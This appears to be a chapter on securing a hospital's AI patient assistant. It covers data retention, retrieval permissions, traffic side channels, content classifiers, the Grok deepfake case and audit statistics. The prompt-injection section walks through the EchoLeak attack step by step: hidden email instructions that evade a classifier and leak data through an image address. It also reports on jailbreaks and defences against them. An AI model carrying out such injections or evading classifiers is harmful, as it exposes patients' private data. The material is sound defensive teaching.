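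In August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Pressing "share" created a page that search engines could find, without warning the user. OpenAI could argue that its users had chosen to make their chats searchable by ticking a box, but in both cases people who wanted to send a chat to one friend lost their privacy.

A long random web address is hard to guess, but anyone who receives it can forward or post it. If the patient wants to show her son the advice about ibuprofen, the hospital can require him to log in with a code she gives him, have the page expire after a week, and tell search engines not to index it. It could also leave out sharing and let her print the reply.

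### How long to keep a conversation

At 100,000 conversations a day, the logs hold 700,000 conversations after a week, three million after 30 days and 36.5 million after a year. A thief who copies them once gets everything the group has kept. Deleting all of it immediately would also harm patients, because the group needs some of the text to investigate complaints about bad advice. But most complaints arrive within days, and staff can save the relevant conversations separately.

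Access records, which show who opened what and when, should be kept much longer than the text of conversations. On 8 November, 33 days after finding the first intrusion, Fireworks confirmed which Notion data attackers had reached. A customer that kept its access records for only a week would have had none left to compare with the supplier's account. A year of access records is far less sensitive than a week of conversations, provided the records don't include patients' questions.

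Copies outside the main log are easy to forget. A patient who complains about a reply may email a screenshot to support, and the ticket system will keep her diagnosis until somebody deletes it. Some of the credentials stolen from Cursor were ones users had sent to its support team. The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to back up their data and models, so each backup needs its own deletion date.

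A court can override any of these dates. For several months in 2025, a US court made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The hospital therefore shouldn't promise patients that their data will always be deleted on schedule.

The group can detect theft from the logs by planting a fake password or key in them. No legitimate program needs it, so a single attempt to use it is strong evidence that someone has read the logs. This won't catch a thief who only wants to read about patients, since they would have no reason to try the password or key.

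### What goes into the model's input

For each reply, the software assembles an input from the standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has retrieved. The model may repeat any part of that input, even if the instructions forbid it. The safest course is to leave out everything the current patient isn't entitled to see.

Retrieval software usually cuts documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Suppose one index covers every patient's letters, and a patient asks about a blood thinner. The search will match letters to hundreds of other people who take it, so perhaps only one of the ten best matches comes from the patient's own letters. If the software passes all ten to the model with an instruction to use only this patient's, the input still contains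 nine passages from strangers' letters. If the software discards those nine first, nothing leaks, but the model has only one useful passage. Applying permissions before the search avoids both problems, because all ten results come from documents that the patient may read.

The system has to take a patient's identity from her login, never from the model or her message. Otherwise, another patient could write "I am Maria Keller" and receive Maria Keller's letters. When a doctor withdraws a letter, the system also has to remove it from the index. The index needs as much protection as the letters because its embeddings can reveal their text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings and recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

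Separate sessions keep one patient's conversation out of another's. In March 2023, a fault in a caching library, which keeps recent data ready for reuse, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. To prevent this, the hospital's software can attach the patient's ID to every cached item and return an item only if its ID matches the login.

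A shared cache can leak information through response times, even when it never returns the wrong text. Hosts often save the model's work on the beginning of a prompt so that the next prompt with the same beginning runs faster. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) found seven providers that shared this cache between customers. An outsider could send a guessed prompt and tell from a quick response that somebody else had recently sent the same one. The hospital can share the cache for its standing instructions, which are the same for everyone, and keep a separate cache for each patient's text.

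Those standing instructions should contain no passwords or keys. Users have been getting chatbots to reveal their instructions since at least February 2023, when a student did so with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The booking tool needs a password, but the password doesn't have to be in the model's input. The model outputs "move appointment to Friday", and ordinary software outside the model adds the password and sends the request. That software should also take the patient's ID from her login, so that the model can't move anyone else's appointment.

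### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot always tell them apart. In a prompt injection, someone writes a command into a web page, email or file, and the model follows it as though it came from the user or provider. An injection can leak data only if the system can access private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

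EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions worded as if for a human reader, which gets them past Microsoft's injection classifier.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
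3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes sensitive information from those documents into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft's page loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, and the researchers used it as a relay. Microsoft said it knew of no customers who had lost data through EchoLeak.

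The hospital's assistant would meet the same conditions if it could read a patient's letters, search the public web and display images. An attacker could put the instructions on a health page about blood thinners and wait for the assistant to read it. Web search could also leak data, because the model could include a diagnosis in a search query or request a page whose address contains it.

### Training resistance or removing a condition

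One approach is to train the model on examples of injected commands so that it learns to ignore them. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that their method, SecAlign, cut the success rates of several attacks to below 10% while the model stayed about as capable as before. The protection looks much weaker when attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, including a later version of SecAlign and several filters. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to keep success rates near zero.

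Frontier models have improved, but none resists every attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a planted page came up in 1,000 of the hospital's conversations a day, a 0.5% rate would mean about five leaks a day. The real number could be higher, because an attacker would reuse the wording that worked best, while the competition's average includes all the failed attempts.

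Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in one coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Newer models may do better, but a provider should check how many attempts a published figure is based on and whether the attackers could adapt to the defence.

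The other approach is to design the system so that a successful injection can't send private data out. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that a written rule forbids, such as sending text from a patient's letter to an outside address.

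CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. But the software enforces the rules even when an injection manipulates the second model. This guarantee depends on how good the rules are, and people have to write them. CaMeL also doesn't stop a planted page from distorting what the second model reports, so a patient could still read a false summary.

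The hospital can get much of this benefit with a simpler design. When the assistant can read a patient's letters, it searches only documents that hospital staff have approved, and the page displays no outside images or links. When a patient wants something from the public web, a separate session without access to the letters handles the request. If 5% of patients need both at once, patients in 5,000 conversations a day will have to carry information between the two sessions themselves. That inconvenience seems acceptable for a medical service, though it might not be for a travel agent.

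This design has a gap, because letters from outside clinics and files that patients upload are both private data and untrusted text. The hospital can't separate the two, so it has to rely on closing the routes by which data could leave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes control over what data an agent may access from control over its inferences, tools and actions, which has to apply at the moment the agent acts. The booking tool, for example, should accept only a date and a time. If it had a free-text notes field that was sent by email, an injected command could put the discharge letter there.

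The Standardization Administration of China requires continuous monitoring of inputs for injection and attempts to steal data. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.5% of conversations would give the hospital's staff 500 false alarms a day, and the EchoLeak attack got past a classifier. Monitoring works better for detecting a campaign of attacks than as the main barrier. The group can reduce the workload by checking replies for attempts to send data out instead, because a reply that tries to load an outside image is rare and easy to recognise.

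### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not the size and timing of the data packets. Chatbots usually send each reply a few tokens at a time so that the patient can start reading at once, and the pattern of packets varies with the text. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used packet sizes to infer the length of each token. From the lengths alone, they reconstructed 29% of assistants' replies and inferred the topic of 55%.

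Providers can hide the lengths of individual tokens by sending several together, but McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that the size and timing of the encrypted traffic can still reveal the topic. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained a classifier on the traffic. For many of the models, it separated the two groups almost perfectly. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, the classifier could, for many models, find 5% to 20% of those conversations without raising a false alarm.

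If one in 10,000 of the hospital's conversations concerned abortion, there would be ten a day. Someone able to watch all the traffic, such as an internet provider under government orders, could correctly identify between one every two days and two a day. The observer would first have to train a classifier on the hospital's assistant, and any registered patient could help by asking the assistant questions. The hospital would see nothing unusual, because the attack only involves watching traffic.

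OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral made a similar change. xAI also added a protection. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, larger groups of tokens and fake packets, and found that each weakened the attack but none fully stopped it.

Because its replies are short, the hospital could go further and hold back each one until it was complete, then pad it to one of a few standard sizes. An observer would then learn little more than roughly how long the answer took, but a patient would wait six seconds at a blank screen for a 300-token reply generated at 50 tokens a second. All the clinics should also share the group's main web address. If the sexual health clinic ran its own copy of the assistant under its own name, the internet provider could learn the topic from the address without analysing any packets.

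## Keeping harmful content out of the system's output

Even if the hospital group's assistant keeps every patient's data secret, it could still help someone poison a relative. The group has to decide what the assistant must never produce, then add safeguards at several points between the training data and the final reply. Every safeguard misses some harmful content, and most also block some harmless questions.

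### Who decides what is harmful

The 31 risk types in GB/T 45654-2025 come from the Chinese government. Providers elsewhere mostly write their own lists, within the law. One example is the version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025.

| Subject | GB/T 45654-2025 | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Promoting terrorism, extremism or violence | Developing weapons, inciting violence |
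| Politics | Subverting state power, separatism, harming the national image | Election misinformation, censorship on a government's behalf |
| Discrimination | Nine types, including region, occupation and health | Hateful or discriminatory behaviour |
| Privacy and reputation | Misusing someone's likeness or personal information, damaging their reputation or honour | Violating privacy, impersonating people |
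| Commercial wrongs | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | Fraud, scams, infringing intellectual property |
| Bad medical advice | Grossly wrong or unhelpful content from a medical service | No ban on errors, but a professional must review medical advice before a consumer gets it |

The two lists conflict on politics. A Chinese provider must suppress content that harms the national image, while Anthropic forbids its customers from using its models to find content for a government to censor.

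Researchers have also tried to build a list that people in many countries could accept. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,126 reported incidents into 12 categories in three layers. The bottom layer covers harms the researchers consider unacceptable everywhere, such as encouraging suicide. The middle layer covers fairness, reliability and social trust, and the top layer covers values that vary between cultures and political systems. A critic of the Chinese list could accept the bottom layer while disputing the top one.

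He and colleagues then tested six models from 2025 on 90 text prompts, and another model scored the replies from 0 to 10. The six averaged 8.1 on the bottom layer, 7.4 on the middle and 7.6 on the top. Claude Opus 4 scored highest overall, at 9.25, and DeepSeek v3 lowest, at 5.58. People reviewed 648 of the 1,620 scores and changed only 17, but they could see the scores they were reviewing, which makes agreement more likely.

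### Should a list like this be a security requirement?

The best argument for an official list of harmful content is that a provider who writes its own can leave out whatever its product does badly. An outside auditor can test against a published list, and annotators and classifiers need written definitions anyway. An error that leads a patient to take a lethal dose is also just as harmful when no attack caused it.

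The main argument against treating a list of harmful content as a security matter is that "security" sounds like neutral engineering, and the list can give political censorship the same standing as a ban on child abuse images. The Standardization Administration of China requires at least 200 filter keywords for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" and 100 for each type of discrimination, but sets no minimum for privacy violations or bad medical advice. Some of the listed risks are also too vague to test for consistently, and a provider that fears punishment for missing harmful content will block too much.

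The standard limits overblocking to some extent. A provider must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to produce illegal content, and must answer all others. Its test questions include some about China's political system, ethnicity and health that the service may not refuse. But a service could pass by giving the official answer to every political question.

The techniques in the rest of this section work with any list, so a provider can adopt the standard's methods without adopting its politics. The hospital group's list might forbid help with poisoning someone or forging prescriptions, encouragement of self-harm, and advice to take dangerous doses. The group also needs a list of what to allow, including frank answers about overdoses, abortion, sex and illegal drugs, because patients have good reasons to ask about these topics.

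### Filtering what the model learns

A model can't easily explain something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pre-training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text related to biological weapons.

The filter's first stage searched for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then be used to select which of the rest to remove. Filtering this way took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the keyword search, or 8.4% of the pre-training documents.

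O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. On the public version of this test, a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which a model couldn't compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering didn't lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

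The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

Filtering the training data didn't stop a model from using dangerous information in a document it was given, so an assistant with a search tool can still look up and use what was filtered out. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activity, helped, but no combination of defenses the researchers tried stopped every attack. Adding false biology documents to the training data showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

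The method suits rare, specialised knowledge that few users need. It works poorly for a hospital because a page that gives a drug's safe dose often gives the dangerous one too. The researchers' list also includes "pathogen", a common word on health pages. If the keyword search flagged half of the group's 10 million pages and the classifier wrongly removed 2% of those, the model would lose 100,000 useful pages. The group also can't filter out what its base model has already learned.

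### Teaching the model to refuse

Safety fine-tuning uses the safety annotations described earlier to show the model how to respond to harmful requests. Good examples do more than refuse. Someone who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous may be suicidal, or may have a toddler who has just swallowed some. In both cases, the model can help by urging them to call emergency services or a poison centre at once and asking what has happened.

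This training adds almost nothing to the cost of each reply, but the annotations are expensive and a model can learn to refuse too much. The training is also weak against people who try to defeat it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model with safety training but no other protection blocked only 14% of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers kept only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training, so the figure is a poor guide to how models handle harmful requests made in plain words, which they probably refuse much more often.

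Later training can accidentally undo the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained a model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The hospital group's fine-tuning on patient messages could also weaken its base model's refusals, so staff should compare the model's answers to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

### Checking requests and replies

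A separate classifier can check each request before the model answers, each reply before the user reads it, or both. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, among the best documented, have a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers like this:

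1. A model without safety training writes requests and replies that cover both halves of the constitution.
2. Software varies them, for example by translating or rewording them, and adds known types of jailbreak.
3. The researchers fine-tune one language model to judge requests and another to judge replies, using these examples along with a large stock of harmless text.
4. In use, the second classifier updates its score with every token and stops the reply as soon as the score passes a threshold.

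An early version of the classifier resisted attacks but refused too many ordinary requests to be usable. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it for rewards of up to $15,000, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method. But it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, or 44,000 of the hospital's conversations a day. The trial also revealed a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The hospital should test the mechanism that stops a reply as carefully as the classifier itself.

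The improved version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods missing from its training data. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor that evaluates the request and reply together. The earlier reply classifier checked replies without the request, and a reply can look harmless until you know the question. The new classifier uses 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers added a first check that uses less.

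The first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that needs very little extra computation because it uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing. The probe averages its scores over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply. In a month of traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier. The final decision combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

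| | First system | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Serious bypasses found per 1,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the new classifiers cost 3.5% as much to run as the earlier ones. Since the earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new ones add about 0.8%, in line with the 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic also reports 87% fewer refusals than with the first system. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop due to the new design is much smaller.

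The evidence that the successor is harder to bypass is also weaker than it looks in the table. Attackers found one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt older system. If the two systems were equally strong, attackers would have about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts. More reassuringly, nobody found a method that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

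These classifiers look for a narrow class of content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A hospital's list of prohibited content is broader and closer to what its patients ordinarily ask, so the hospital should expect more harmless questions to be refused. Because it runs an open-weight model, it can read the model's internal activations and train its own probe on them, which customers of a closed model can't do.

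### Why most blocked conversations are harmless

Suppose 100 of the assistant's 100,000 daily conversations seek harmful content. The group's check catches 95 of them and wrongly stops 0.5% of the other 99,900, or about 500. The share of blocked conversations that are really harmful is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.005 \times 99{,}900} = \frac{95}{594.5} \approx 16\%$$

The check also misses five harmful conversations a day. It classifies more than 99% of all conversations correctly, but five out of six of the conversations it blocks are harmless, because harmless conversations are so much more common. If it wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless conversations, it would block 50 of them a day, and 66% of all blocked conversations would be harmful.

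Questions about overdoses, opioids or sexual health will often set off false alarms, while a question about a sprained ankle hardly ever will. The people wrongly refused may include some of those who most need an answer. To measure how false alarms differ between topics, the group can have clinicians read a sample of blocked conversations on each one.

The group can also have nurses review the blocked conversations, which is gentler than refusing and would let a patient in danger reach a person. At two minutes each, reviewing all 595 would take about 20 hours a day, which is expensive but possible for a large hospital group.

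### What a second check adds

The group can add a second check with the same error rates and block a conversation if either check flags it, which catches more harm, or only if both do, which stops fewer harmless conversations. The benefit depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes.

If their errors are independent, the second check catches 95% of what the first one misses, just as it does with everything else. The "either" rule then lets through

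$$100 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25$$

harmful conversations a day, or one every four days. In practice, a request that fools one classifier often fools another that learned from similar examples. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a reply check to a request check cut successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, so the second check stopped three-quarters of what the first had missed. The rows marked "overlapping" in this table use that proportion, and assume that the second check repeats 40% of the first one's false alarms.

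| Rule | Errors | Harmful conversations that pass each day | Harmless ones stopped | Share of blocked conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | | 5 | 500 | 16% |
| Either objects | Independent | 0.25 | 997 | 9% |
| Either objects | Overlapping | 1.25 | 799 | 11% |
| Both object | Independent | 9.75 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Both object | Overlapping | 8.75 | 200 | 31% |

If the two checks made exactly the same mistakes, the second would change nothing. Shared mistakes do the most harm under the "both" rule, where they raise the number of harmless conversations stopped from 2.5 to 200.

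It therefore makes sense to choose checks that work differently from each other. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two ordinary classifiers, one larger than the other, on recorded attacks. The two classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

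Running a check that uses little compute, followed by one that uses more, resembles the "both" rule, because the second check runs only on what the first flags. The first check therefore has to be very sensitive. If the hospital's first check flagged 5,500 conversations a day and missed only one harmful one, the second would have far fewer conversations to process, and patients wouldn't notice the roughly 5,400 false alarms it cleared.

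### Limits on accounts

A person whose request is blocked can try again. If a check has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Suspending the account after three blocked attempts cuts that chance to 14%. GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to set and announce a suspension rule based on repeated harmful inputs or the number of harmful inputs in one day.

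The rule costs little to run, but false alarms make it risky. A patient who has 300 conversations a year would be wrongly blocked 1.5 times on average, with a 19% chance of three or more wrongful blocks. Counting only blocks within a single day is much safer, unless the patient's illness triggers the check every time. People can also get around the rule by opening new accounts, although that is harder at a hospital that ties each account to a patient record.

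The group shouldn't suspend patients who write about harming themselves, however often they do it. Those conversations should go to a trained person immediately.

### Reports from users and victims

The standard also requires a way to complain and a time limit for handling complaints. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to put on the list, such as an assistant that is rude to elderly patients. The main cost is paying staff to read them.

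The five harmful conversations that get through each day will rarely be reported, because the person got what they asked for. A patient given a wrong dose may not know it is wrong. The person in a fake sexual image may not use the service or know the image exists.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, studied this last problem by searching 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 of the women members, about one in six, to sexual deepfakes. That count includes old search results and pages that only advertise tools for making such images. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

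US and UK rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. Even a short deadline starts only after the victim finds and reports the image, and by then others may have copied it. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to judge success by how many images are prevented instead of how many are taken down.

### Labels on generated media

A label identifies a picture or recording as artificial, either to people or to their software. It can be visible text, a signed note in the file's metadata, or a watermark, which is a faint pattern spread through the image or sound. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's requirement to mark generated content in a machine-readable way has also applied to systems that were on the market before August, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

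Labels are easy to add and help prevent deception. If the hospital generated a video of a doctor explaining an operation, a label would stop patients from thinking that the doctor exists. But many websites discard metadata when someone uploads a file, and some open-weight generators add no mark at all, so a missing label doesn't prove that an image is real. A label also doesn't help a woman whose colleagues see a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

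### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late 2025, users of the social network X could reply to someone's photograph and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to change it. Grok would edit the photo to show the person, sometimes a child, undressed or in a sexual pose, then post the result publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough to produce these images.

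The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images and estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the 23,000 as a minimum, but it is better read as an estimate. The sample would have contained only about 100 such images, so the margin of error is about 20% either way.

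Users got these images by asking for them in plain words, without a sophisticated jailbreak. xAI had promoted a "spicy" mode for adult content, and Vergnolle cites reports that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X did not mention Grok in its three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, and in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Lawsuits also accuse xAI of training on such material and of leaving out standard safeguards.

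On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Days later it said the account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, welcomed the change but continued the investigation it had opened on 12 January.

The problem continued after the changes. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In October, Ofcom announced further restrictions on Grok and tighter age checks on X.

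Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, but the larger investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom narrowed its case against X to illegal content and complaint handling, and on 14 October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open after that. The European Commission had not reached a decision on Grok either when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

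The UK case also exposed a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, as dig.watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Ofcom could investigate X because people shared the images there, but it might have had no power over a private chatbot that produced equally harmful content.

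Since 2 December, the EU has banned anyone from offering an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, Faisal reports. Providers need adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Software can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it consented, so the simplest way to comply is to refuse all intimate edits of real people.

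Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced its existing rules. The new ban has the advantage of applying to the tool's maker before any victim has to find and report an image. But it also depends on enforcement. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

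## Testing the whole system and handling failures

Before patients can use the hospital group's assistant, an outside assessor has to judge it. An appendix to GB/T 45654-2025, from the Standardization Administration of China, gives the assessor a procedure with fixed sample sizes and pass marks. Its output tests cover only what the model writes, so the group also has to test the service around the model. The group also has to decide beforehand what to do when a failure reaches a patient.

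### A worked audit

The assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 types of risk and every language the assistant supports. A second bank holds at least 500 questions the model must refuse, and a third holds at least 500 it must answer. The provider updates all three banks monthly.

People mark the answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random from the main bank, and software marks the answers to a separate draw of 1,000. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The assessor also draws 300 questions from each of the smaller banks. Suppose the hospital's assistant gets these results:

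| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, marked by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 931 | Pass |
| Acceptable answers, marked by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 948 | Pass |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 288 | Pass |
| Questions it must answer | 300 | At most 15 refused | 19 | Fail |

The assistant fails the audit because it has to pass every test. The limit on needless refusals matters because a model that refused nearly everything would do well on the other three tests. Clinicians who read the 19 refusals might find that most concerned overdoses or abortion, topics that the group's own list allows.

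The bank of questions that the model must refuse has to cover only the 17 risks under "socialist core values" and discrimination, so the group would add its own questions about poisoning someone, forging prescriptions and obtaining other patients' records.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. The assessor therefore has to mark answers without the hospital's output filters, so the result covers only the model. A second round of tests should go through the public website with the filters and the rest of the system switched on. Staff can create two invented patients, give each a discharge letter, and try to read one patient's letter from the other's account. They can also put a hidden command in a test document to see whether the assistant follows it, or check whether a conversation remains in the logs and backups after its deletion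 date.

### What the figures can establish

Suppose the model's true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, just below the pass mark. In a test of 1,000 questions it will get 890 right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.89 \times 0.11} \approx 9.9$$

A score of 900 is about one standard deviation above the average, so this model passes about one time in six. If the draws for people and software were independent, it would pass both about one time in 36. But two draws of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 share about 500 questions, which raises the chance to roughly one in 15, even if people and software mark identically.

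A model needs about 917 acceptable answers to show with 95% confidence that its true rate of acceptable answers is at least 90%, so the hospital's 931 is enough. The refusal tests are less precise because they use fewer questions. A model whose true rate of refusing what it should refuse is only 93% would pass about one time in ten. The hospital's 19 needless refusals are consistent with a true rate of needless refusals from 4% to 10%. A model with a true rate of 4% is within the limit but would fail about one time in seven.

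A provider could also repeat a test until it passed. The assessor should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

An assistant can get a good overall score and still fail on the subjects that matter most to a hospital. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the others. Four of these other risks concern medical and other sensitive services (two risks) or privacy and personal information (two risks), so a bank of 2,000 may contain only 80 questions on all four. A draw of 1,000 would include about 40 of them, and the assistant could get them all wrong and still score 96%. The hospital needs a separate medical test that uses questions patients actually ask and has clinicians mark the answers.

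Rare failures are harder to rule out. If the assistant leaks nothing in 1,000 independent tests, the highest leak rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.3\%$$

At 100,000 conversations a day, that limit is 300 leaks a day. To lower it to ten a day, the group needs 30,000 tests without a leak, and to lower it to one, 300,000. Running 300,000 tests equals three days of normal traffic, which is practical if software runs the conversations and checks them for the details of invented patients.

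Even then, the tests have to resemble real use. If 1,000 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 100 questions, they may give little more information than 100 tests, which would raise the limit to close to 3%. The marking also has to be accurate, because software that recognises only 80% of leaks raises the limit from 0.3% to nearly 0.4%. An attacker won't choose questions at random either, so a low average leak rate is weak evidence of what a determined person can extract.

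### Combining failure rates across stages

A patient's phone number leaks from the trained model only if the masking software misses it, the annotator lets it pass, the model memorises it, and the check on finished replies fails to block it. Multiplying the failure rates measured separately at each stage gives the probability of a leak only if the failures are independent.

Suppose each of the 200,000 messages contains one phone number, and in 2,000 of them the patient wrote the number in words. OpenAI's masking model missed about a third of details written that way. The hospital's output check compares digits, so it misses every number written in words. The other rates in this table are assumptions.

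| | All messages | Number in digits (198,000) | Number in words (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking misses the number | 1% | 0.67% | 33% |
| Annotator doesn't report it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model can reproduce it | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Output check misses it | 3% | 2% | 100% |
| Messages that could leak | 0.3 | 0.13 | 3.3 |

Multiplying the rates in the first column gives 0.3 leaked messages, which suggests the group will probably have no leak. Treating the two kinds of message separately gives about 3.4, or 11 times as many. The estimates differ because writing the number in words defeats two of the stages at once, even though the stages seem independent on average.

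Multiplication is always valid if each rate is measured on what the earlier stages let through:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(M)\,P(A \mid M)\,P(R \mid M, A)\,P(O \mid M, A, R)$$

Here M means masking misses the number, A means the annotator passes it, R means the model can reproduce it, and O means the output check misses it. The vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the separate rates gives the same answer only when an earlier failure doesn't change the chance of a later one. For instance, if a nurse reads a random 5% of replies, each reply has a 95% chance of going unread whatever it contains, so the group can multiply by 95%.

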